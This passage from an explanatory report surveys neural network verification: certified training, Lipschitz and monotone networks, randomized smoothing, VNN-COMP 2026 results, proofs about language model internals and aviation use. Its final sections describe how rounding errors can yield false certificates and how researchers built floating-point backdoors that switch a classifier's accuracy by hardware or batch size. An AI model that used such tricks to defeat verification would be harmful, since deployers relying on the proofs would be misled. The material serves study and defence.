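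SABR, a competing method, runs an attack first and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the point the attack finds. Developers can adjust the size of the box, as they can α. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR carefully, it did about as well as MTL-IBP, so being able to adjust the mixture seems to matter more than the exact formula.

### Results in 2026

For the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues report on six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories.

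| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

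Because of the timeouts, we can't tell which of the first two networks is more robust. The standard one is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, and the wider one on between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues consider verification a growing bottleneck for this reason.

Progress has been slow at the larger perturbation budget, 8/255. De Palma and colleagues list a 2021 network, trained with plain interval training, that had 48.94% ordinary accuracy and 34.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best certified accuracy in their table is only half a percentage point higher, though ordinary accuracy has risen by eight points.

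Even the progress in ordinary accuracy may come more from careful tuning than from better methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used the same automatic search to find good settings for four training methods, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark. They compared each method's full range of trade-offs, not just one network per method. At 8/255, plain interval training and other older methods did about as well as SABR and MTL-IBP, but the newer methods were clearly better at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

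Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results tend to be too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. When the team repeated its CIFAR-10 search using separate images to choose the settings, every method did worse on the test set.

Researchers can reduce verification time without losing much. Checking the MTL-IBP networks from one of these searches at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds, and the best trade-offs were the same. Kaulen and colleagues recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than spending more time to certify a few extra images.

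Learning from an adversarially trained network may recover some accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a new network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one, while a bound loss keeps it verifiable. This significantly improved the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, and the new networks had far higher certified accuracy than their teachers. But they still have lower ordinary accuracy than adversarially trained networks.

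### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A second approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖.

Suppose a classifier has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 in the ℓ2 norm, and its top two scores for an image are 0.5 apart. Moving the image by a distance r then moves the vector of scores by at most r. The gap shrinks most when the top score falls and the second score rises by r/√2 each, which narrows it by √2·r. The predicted class therefore can't change while √2·r is below 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

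As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, this certificate requires only the single run of the network that already produces the scores, so no search is needed.

This method doesn't work for ordinary networks because the known bounds on their Lipschitz constants are far too large. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' constants. ReLU has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If each of ten linear layers can at most double a vector's length, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of only about 0.0003. The true constant may be much smaller, since each layer may stretch a different direction the most.

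Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, explain that more accurate methods rely on semidefinite programs, a type of optimization problem. These programs cover the whole network at once, so they become too large for big networks. Their method replaces the single large condition with smaller conditions on each layer, projected onto a few random directions.

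Most Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid the problem by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. A developer can divide a layer's weights by its maximum stretch, or use an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales signals by their spread, also has to change because it can magnify small differences. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) replaces it with a layer that only subtracts the average.

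A network whose scores can't change quickly as its input changes has trouble separating similar images of different classes. Larger margins give larger certified radii but usually lower accuracy. Developers can adjust this trade-off through the loss's temperature, a setting that controls how much training rewards further increases in the margin.

Lipschitz-bounded networks have done especially poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them up to a billion parameters and reports improvements of 8% over earlier work at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 3% at 36/255. Making the networks deeper or wider improved results, so further scaling may help. These budgets are small for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 color values. Spread evenly across those values, a budget of 1 changes each by about two-thirds of a step on the 255-step color scale, and 36/255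 changes each by less than a tenth of a step.

The same idea works for ℓ∞ changes if each unit outputs the largest difference between any input and its corresponding weight. If no input changes by more than ε, the output can't change by more than ε. SortNet, an architecture based on this principle, has 54.84% ordinary and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is almost five points above the best MTL-IBP figure from 2026. At 2/255, SortNet does much worse than MTL-IBP, with 67.72% ordinary and 56.94% certified accuracy.

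### Monotone networks

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. Some applications require this property. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that predict how many rows a database query will return, and networks that choose the quality of a video stream. Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, covers networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component.

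In these benchmarks, verifiers check the property after training. For the aircraft component, they check it only around particular data points, for shifts of 5% to 20%. A developer can instead guarantee monotonicity for every input by making all the weights zero or positive and using activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. Raising an input then cannot lower any value that depends on it, including the output.

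With ReLU alone, such a network can only represent functions whose slope never decreases. It couldn't learn, for example, that each increase in bandwidth improves video quality less than the last. An activation function that levels off, such as one that caps its output at 1, removes this restriction.

A Lipschitz bound gives another way to build a monotone network. Suppose g is a network whose output can't fall by more than L when the input x₁ rises by 1. Then

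f(x) = g(x) + L·x₁

can't fall when x₁ rises, because the added term makes up for the largest possible drop. The weights of g can be positive or negative, so g can represent more complicated functions.

Monotonicity also makes other proofs easy. If the output never falls when any input rises, then over a box of inputs it is lowest when every input is at its minimum and highest when every input is at its maximum. Running the network on those two points gives the exact range.

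Restricting a network to monotone functions lowers its accuracy only slightly when the real relationship is monotone, because the restriction excludes only wrong answers. The method is of little use for recognizing photographs, since there is no pixel that always makes an image look more like a dog when that pixel gets brighter.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for almost any classifier without examining its weights. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and runs the network f on them. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common answer.

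Suppose f answers "dog" on a fraction p of all noisy copies of x, where p is more than one half. An attacker moves x by a distance r. We can find how far the share of "dog" answers could fall:

1. We know only p, so we have to assume the worst about which noisy copies get the answer "dog".
2. The attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r in one direction. The share of "dog" answers falls most if those answers all lie on the side that the cloud is moving away from, behind a flat boundary.
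3. Measured along the direction of the shift, the noise has an ordinary bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. For the region behind the boundary to contain a fraction p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
4. After the shift, the center of the cloud is r closer to the boundary, so the share of "dog" answers is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

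This share stays above one half as long as Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ is positive. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. No other arrangement of answers can give a smaller radius than the flat boundary does for the same p.

The formula is exact, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. The developer estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If the network labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies "dog", then with 99.9% confidence p is at least about 0.976, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to just under 1. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 test images could produce up to about ten false certificates on average.

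Sampling also limits the radius when every noisy copy gives the same answer. If the true probability is p, then n copies all agree with probability pⁿ. The lower limit at 99.9% confidence is therefore the p for which pⁿ = 0.001. For σ = 0.5, the largest possible radii are:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
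| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Ten times as many runs add only about 0.3 to 0.5 to the radius. If each run takes a millisecond, a certificate based on 100,000 runs in sequence takes 100 seconds. The system can answer without a certificate after far fewer runs, but it is then more likely to report the wrong majority. Jovanović and colleagues note that smoothing scales to larger networks than bound-based methods, but that the extra work for each answer makes it unsuitable for some applications.

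Doubling σ doubles the radius for the same p, but it also makes the noisy images harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the noise is typically about half the distance from black to white. Developers usually train the network to classify noisy images, and they accept lower accuracy on fine details.

Smoothing works best for ℓ2 changes. An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 on a CIFAR-10 image also covers every change of up to about 5/255 per value, but on a photograph with 150,528 values it covers less than 1/255 per value.

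### Repairing a network with proof

All the methods described so far either apply from the start of training or surround the whole network. Provable repair starts with a trained network that violates a property, changes its weights as little as possible, and proves that the new network satisfies the property.

The network from the previous section shows how this works:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

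Suppose the output must never exceed 0.4. The verifier returns the counterexample x = 0.45, where y is also 0.45. A developer could reduce the first output weight from 1 to 0.889, which brings y down to 0.4 at that point. But y is still about 0.444 at x = 0.5, so the verifier would find another counterexample, which is the usual problem with patching one reported input at a time.

A repair can cover the whole range at once. Call the two output weights a and b, so that y = a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(x − 0.5). If only these two weights change, each ReLU still switches on at the same x as before, and y remains a straight line between the points −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The highest value of a straight line over an interval is at one of its ends, so the property holds everywhere if it holds at those four points. The first two always give y = 0. The others require

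0.5·a ≤ 0.4 and a − 0.5·b ≤ 0.4.

Setting a = 0.8 and leaving b = 2 satisfies both conditions, and no further search is needed. But this changes the output at x = 1 from 0 to −0.2. If the original output was correct, the developer can add the condition a − 0.5·b = 0, and the repair becomes a = 0.8 and b = 1.6. In general, finding the smallest such change is an easily solved optimization problem with linear conditions.

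This kind of repair suits small input regions or properties with only a few inputs, because a large network has too many straight pieces to list over a region with thousands of inputs. Changing earlier layers also moves the points where the ReLUs switch, so the four-point argument no longer works.

Verification-guided training repairs a network over repeated rounds instead of finding an exact repair in one calculation. The developer verifies the network, adds any counterexamples to the training data, retrains and verifies again. This resembles the cycle of attack and retraining, except that it stops only when the verifier finds a proof. That may never happen, because retraining can fix one region and break another, or the verifier may run out of time.

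Ladner and colleagues include a set of networks called cersyve, whose developers also provide tools for adversarial and verification-guided training. Each network is a safety certificate for a control task, marking the states from which a controller can keep a system safe. The verifier must prove that no marked state breaks a safety limit and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. The proof covers the whole bounded state space, not just small regions around data points. Such proofs are feasible partly because the nine tasks have only two to six state variables.

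### Which flaws are gone before deployment

Monotone design and successful repair remove a flaw completely, at least within the stated range of inputs. If correct answers already satisfy the property, enforcing it may reduce accuracy only slightly. But the developer has to know the property in advance and be able to write it down.

After certified training, the certified accuracy gives an estimate of how often new images will be safe, but no single image is proven safe until someone runs the verifier on it. Athavale and colleagues note that local checks can miss unsafe behavior elsewhere in the input space. Their verifier covers all pairs of nearby inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, but the widest networks they tested had 500 ReLUs.

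Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing can certify each new input as it arrives, so a system could send any image with a small certified radius to a person for review. But a confident wrong answer still gets a certificate, because local robustness doesn't depend on the true label.

For image classifiers at ε = 8/255, training a network to be provable still reduces accuracy too much for most uses. The standard MTL-IBP network has 57.19% ordinary accuracy and at most 36.83% robust accuracy, counting every timeout as robust. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench has 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A new attack would have to halve that robust accuracy before the MTL-IBP network became the safer choice on average. The case for a certified network is stronger at 2/255, where the loss of ordinary accuracy is much smaller, or when the system can refuse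 to act on inputs without a certificate.

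## Which networks and properties can be verified today?

Verifiers can settle most questions about small networks with few inputs, and many questions about image classifiers with a few million parameters, especially those trained with verification in mind. Researchers have also proved properties of parts of small language models, often for input changes too small to turn one word into another.

The most systematic evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, and a second track had 245.

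### Rules and scoring

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a group of related problems, such as one image classifier with 100 test images. The organizers run every tool on rented computers of similar cost, and the time limits for a benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". Nobody knows the answer to most problems in advance, so the organizers accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

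The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Without this step, one sentence-classification benchmark would dominate the result. It has 1,080 problems, almost a third of the main track, and its networks have only about 4,000 parameters.

A tool that scores 100 earned at least as many points as any other, but it may still have left many problems unsolved. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and a benchmark needs votes from at least half of them. This probably favors networks that existing tools can already handle.

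### What the tools solved

α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 94% of the problems. The table shows the top five tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
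| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple first attacks the network with projected gradient descent. If the attack finds no counterexample, it computes a bound by linear relaxation, adjusts the slopes to tighten it, and stops if the bound is still too loose. It never splits a problem into branches. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods seem to matter mainly for proofs. Part of the gap may be due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

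### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the second-placed tool over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", which usually means that people described what they wanted and an AI model wrote the program.

Vibecheck combines many established methods, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and linear relaxation with adjustable slopes. Its developers describe its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new". Much of the hard work was already available in published papers and open code. Even so, Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that settled 1,378 problems without a graphics processor.

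The competition tested Vibecheck's answers but not its code. The organizers checked its counterexamples by running the networks, and no other tool found a valid counterexample to any of its 1,947 proofs. This is good evidence that it rarely makes mistakes, but a false proof would go unnoticed if every other tool also missed the counterexample. According to VNN-COMP, Bak is also one of the competition's general chairs and helped propose several of the benchmarks. The result files and scoring scripts are public, so others can check the ranking.

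### Collision avoidance and other solved problems

The ACAS Xu networks show how much faster verification has become. The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of the speedup comes from faster computers.

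The networks are still too hard for the simplest methods. SuperSimple settled only 92 of the 186 problems.

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
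| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generated road images (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

A verifier can settle a problem by showing that the network violates the property. In the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 127 of the 180 properties and proved only 25. A third of the benchmark's networks had ordinary training, with nothing to make them robust. The benchmark also tests speed, with an average limit of 30 seconds per problem.

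The benchmarks' developers also selected the problems, so the share of them that a tool settles doesn't measure the share of all inputs it could settle. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, they removed every image that basic linear relaxation could verify, so the 80% of problems that α,β-CROWN settled includes none of these easy cases.

The selection was harsher in a benchmark of networks produced by certified training. The benchmark's developer chose ten problems for each of six networks: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took it 10 to 100 seconds, three that took up to 1,000 seconds and three that it had not settled in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, where the average time limit was six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 problems. SuperSimple found all 11 known counterexamples but no proofs.

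### Controllers, power grids and object detection

Many properties in the competition concern physical systems rather than small changes to pictures. In one benchmark, verifiers check whether a neural-network controller keeps a small drone stable. Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero when the drone is at its target and positive everywhere else. If every step of the controller lowers V, the drone can't drift away and eventually settles at the target.

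The verifier has to prove this for every state in which V lies between two limits. The network in this benchmark has only 275 parameters and six inputs, and the average time limit is 27 seconds. To keep the problem simple, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof therefore applies to this imitation, which may differ slightly from the real drone.

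Another benchmark covers networks that predict how much power each generator in an electrical grid should produce to meet demand. The verifier has to prove that, for small changes in demand, the prediction never breaks limits on voltage, power flow or generation by more than a stated amount. The networks have up to 680,000 parameters, and calculating the violations involves sines and cosines, which verifiers that support only ReLU can't handle.

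Another network is a reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2, which takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and divides them into a grid of 13 by 13 cells, with five candidate boxes per cell. The property to verify is that under any small change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. If it holds, no such change can make the object disappear completely, but the detector may still report objects that aren't there.

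A new file format lets the competition include more kinds of properties. The old format could describe only a single run of one network, while the new one can also describe comparisons between two networks or two runs of the same network, which fairness and monotonicity properties require. Two benchmarks in the second track use it for such comparisons on ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN earned at least as many points as any other tool on each of the six benchmarks in that track.

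### Why the number of parameters is misleading

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In its 18 problems, the allowed changes range from one pixel of a photograph to all 150,528 color values. The first layer of VGG-16 applies 64 filters to patches of three by three pixels, so a single pixel can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of that layer's 3.2 million units. The effect spreads in later layers, but far fewer ReLUs are likely to switch between active and inactive than when every pixel can change. A claim to have verified VGG-16 therefore means little unless it specifies which changes to the image were allowed.

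The number of inputs can matter more than the number of parameters. In the cGAN benchmark, one network generates an image of a road from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle ahead. A second network estimates that distance from the image, and the verifier must prove that the estimate is close to the distance given to the first. Some of these combined networks have 68 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems. With five inputs, halving every range gives only 32 pieces, so it is practical for a verifier to split the inputs many times.

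Small networks can also be very hard to verify. One benchmark encodes logical formulas as networks with 100 to 35,000 parameters, using the same kind of encoding as the proof that verification is NP-complete.

The number of unstable ReLUs, which can be either active or inactive within the perturbation set, is often a better guide. ReluSplitter, a tool for making harder benchmarks, takes a network and rewrites it so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units. For example, suppose a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 3. Its ReLU is always active and simply outputs z. But z also equals

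2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of these new ReLUs are unstable. The output hasn't changed for any input, but the verifier now has two units that it must approximate or split. Certified training tends to have the opposite effect because it rewards networks whose bounds are tight.

The number of parameters does matter for memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard verifiers must hold all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor. If a verifier bounds 10,000 units in terms of 10,000 earlier ones, it may need 100 million coefficients, or about 400 megabytes, for that pair of layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two methods that developers use to train large models across several processors. This makes room for larger networks but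 doesn't in itself make the bounds tighter.

### Why transformers are harder

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, pose another difficulty that is largely unrelated to size. Their main component is the attention head, which sets how much each part of the input, such as a token in a sentence, draws on every other part. The head computes a score for each pair of parts, then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

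Both steps are difficult for a verifier. The head computes each score by multiplying two sets of numbers that both depend on the input, and simple bounds don't account for this shared dependence. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, interval bounds put x · x between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative.

Softmax weights also depend on each other, because they must add up to 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights, which lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. A verifier that looks at each range separately can't rule out that the first two weights are both 0.5. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest. Their method includes the condition on the sum. It also describes products with polynomials, so it can represent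 x · x exactly.

The competition's transformers are much smaller than the ones in commercial products. The transformer benchmark has two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three, each with three attention heads per layer and around 70,000 parameters. Their developers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard type of layer with another that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the perturbation budget is only 1/255.

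### What researchers have proved about language models

Language models add the problem of choosing a perturbation set. Checking every variation of a text one by one is usually impossible. If each of 20 words has five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions of the text, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Researchers therefore work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. They can enclose a group of embeddings in a box or a zonotope and prove a property for every point inside it. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes in this way to certify fairness properties.

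The easiest approach is to verify only a small classifier that takes a language model's embeddings as input. The competition's sentence benchmark, safeNLP, does this for two tasks: recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognizing medical questions that a chatbot shouldn't answer carelessly. Its developers proceed as follows:

1. They take a sentence and produce variations of it with typing errors, changed words and complete rewordings.
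2. A language model converts each version into an embedding, in this benchmark a list of 30 numbers.
3. They draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
4. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

The proof covers the two-layer classifier but not the language model that produces the embeddings. A rewording that nobody thought of could have an embedding outside the verified box. The developers suggest using such classifiers as filters that check a message before it reaches a larger system.

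Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that an attention head inside a language model would still give its largest weight to the same token if every number in every token's embedding could change by up to ε. Their largest detailed tests used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters.

Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that seem to detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences that contained the same name twice. At ε = 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 sentences but the other on only one sentence. The second head was less consistent even when the input was unchanged, picking out the repeated name in 36 of the 60 sentences. Researchers can therefore use the method to find which explanations of a model's inner workings hold only for the exact input they studied.

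These certificates provide almost no evidence of robustness to attacks, though. At ε between 0.001 and 0.002, the allowed change is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The perturbation set therefore contains only one real text, the original, and an attacker who types messages can't produce any of the other points.

The results for the first layer are full proofs. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace everything before the layer with a linear approximation and add an allowance for the error. They estimate this error from samples and, for GPT-2's final output, double it to be safe. They call these results sound, and a search for counterexamples found none in 450 tests. But samples can miss the worst case, so these results don't meet the usual standard for verification. The method also includes a formula for a guaranteed limit on the error, but that limit is much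 looser than the sampled estimate.

Verification quickly becomes harder as models grow. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified ones may well be safe.

Other researchers are adapting existing verification methods to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA and represents the set of inputs as a zonotope. It explains that verifiers usually give up completeness, but not soundness, to handle large networks. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, which aims to represent sets of values in a way that suits large GPT models.

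None of these results comes close to proving that a chatbot will refuse forbidden requests. Such a proof would need a definition of a forbidden request and a perturbation set that includes every way of wording one. It would also have to cover the whole answer, which a language model writes one token at a time, with each token affecting the next.

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), constraint solvers and bound-based methods work only on small networks so far, and researchers still lack a good mathematical description of changes in meaning. The paper predicts that progress on bounds will make some individual properties provable for models with billions of parameters. That seems plausible for simple properties, such as stability under small changes to an embedding. But current tools already struggle with GPT-2, and more computing power won't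 provide a mathematical description of changes in meaning.

### Use in aviation

Aviation is a natural place to use verification because regulators must approve safety-critical equipment before it goes in an aircraft. A manufacturer would have to show that a neural network performs its intended function and has no unintended ones. Collins Aerospace, a large maker of aircraft equipment, argues that checking the network's correctness and robustness is a crucial part of showing this.

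Collins contributed the competition's benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump. The networks read sensor measurements taken over a period of time and estimate how much longer the component will last. Airlines could use the estimate to replace parts only when necessary, and pilots could see it during a flight. The benchmark includes three kinds of property:

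- **Robustness:** the estimate stays close to its original value when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when the inputs do.
- **If-then rules:** the estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

Seven tools settled all 62 problems, so verifying networks of this size is no longer the main obstacle, at least for properties like these. The tools found that 17 of the properties were false, and an engineer would have to decide for each one whether to change the network or the property.

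Networks that process camera images are harder to verify. Another benchmark has a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using such images. It is connected to a second network that generates the images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and a real camera could record others.

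Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, published a joint report in April 2023 on using formal methods to gain assurance about machine learning. The report shows EASA's interest in the approach but does not amount to approving a product because of it. Collins presents its benchmark as a realistic example for future aircraft systems, and the ACAS Xu networks that researchers verified came from a prototype. Ladner and colleagues give no example of a certified product that relies on neural network verification.

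## How can a verified network still fail?

A verified network can still fail if the deployed program doesn't compute exactly the function in the proof, the verifier has a bug, or the verified property leaves out something people care about. Researchers have produced examples of all three problems, some of which are much easier to prevent than others.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) exactly but not 16,777,217.

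The result of an addition can therefore depend on its order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

On the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216, and the 1 disappears. The 64-bit format gives 1 in both cases, but it has the same problem with numbers above 2⁵³.

Each unit in a network adds up many products, sometimes thousands. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch, so the same weights can give slightly different scores on different machines. The differences are usually harmless, but they can change the network's answer when the top two scores are almost equal.

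Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such near-ties. They trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, using ordinary adversarial training, and did not tamper with the weights. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. The search had three steps:

1. Take a test image that MIPVerify proves robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
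2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the perturbation set where the correct class has almost the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that image, without leaving the perturbation set, until the network gives a wrong answer on a real computer.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing a network's convolutional layers, 320 cases in total. It succeeded in 82 of them, 66 with photographs and 16 with digits. For all 82, MIPVerify had certified that no such image existed. A fast method called Winograd convolution, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

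Verifiers with looser bounds are somewhat protected from rounding errors, because the slack in their bounds can be larger than the errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard had to build a special network to make CROWN give a wrong result.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that uses Lipschitz constants, computes with exact fractions, and has a formal proof of its own correctness. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at tiny radii, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around certified test images found none.

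Murray then altered the digit classifier as a dishonest developer might, adding one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The two steps almost entirely cancel out in exact arithmetic, but in the 32-bit format, numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so the subtraction leaves rounding errors that are large compared with the scores.

The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier ignores such constants, so it still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. The search could have missed others, so both counts are lower bounds.

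Jia and Rinard warn that a developer who proves robustness at ε = 0.1 and claims it only at 0.09999 to allow for rounding error still has no guarantee. This error has no proven limit, and someone who controls the weights can make it much larger.

### Networks that behave differently in deployment

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose answers depend on the computer that runs them. They added a backdoor to a digit classifier that was 98.11% accurate. The backdoor needs no special input, unlike the cryptographic backdoors described earlier.

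The backdoor includes an added unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. This result determines whether the rest of the backdoor changes the network's answer. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit, while another was accurate in 32-bit but not in 64-bit.

Szász and colleagues also built three networks whose behavior depends on the order of the additions. On the same type of graphics processor and with the same software, one scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

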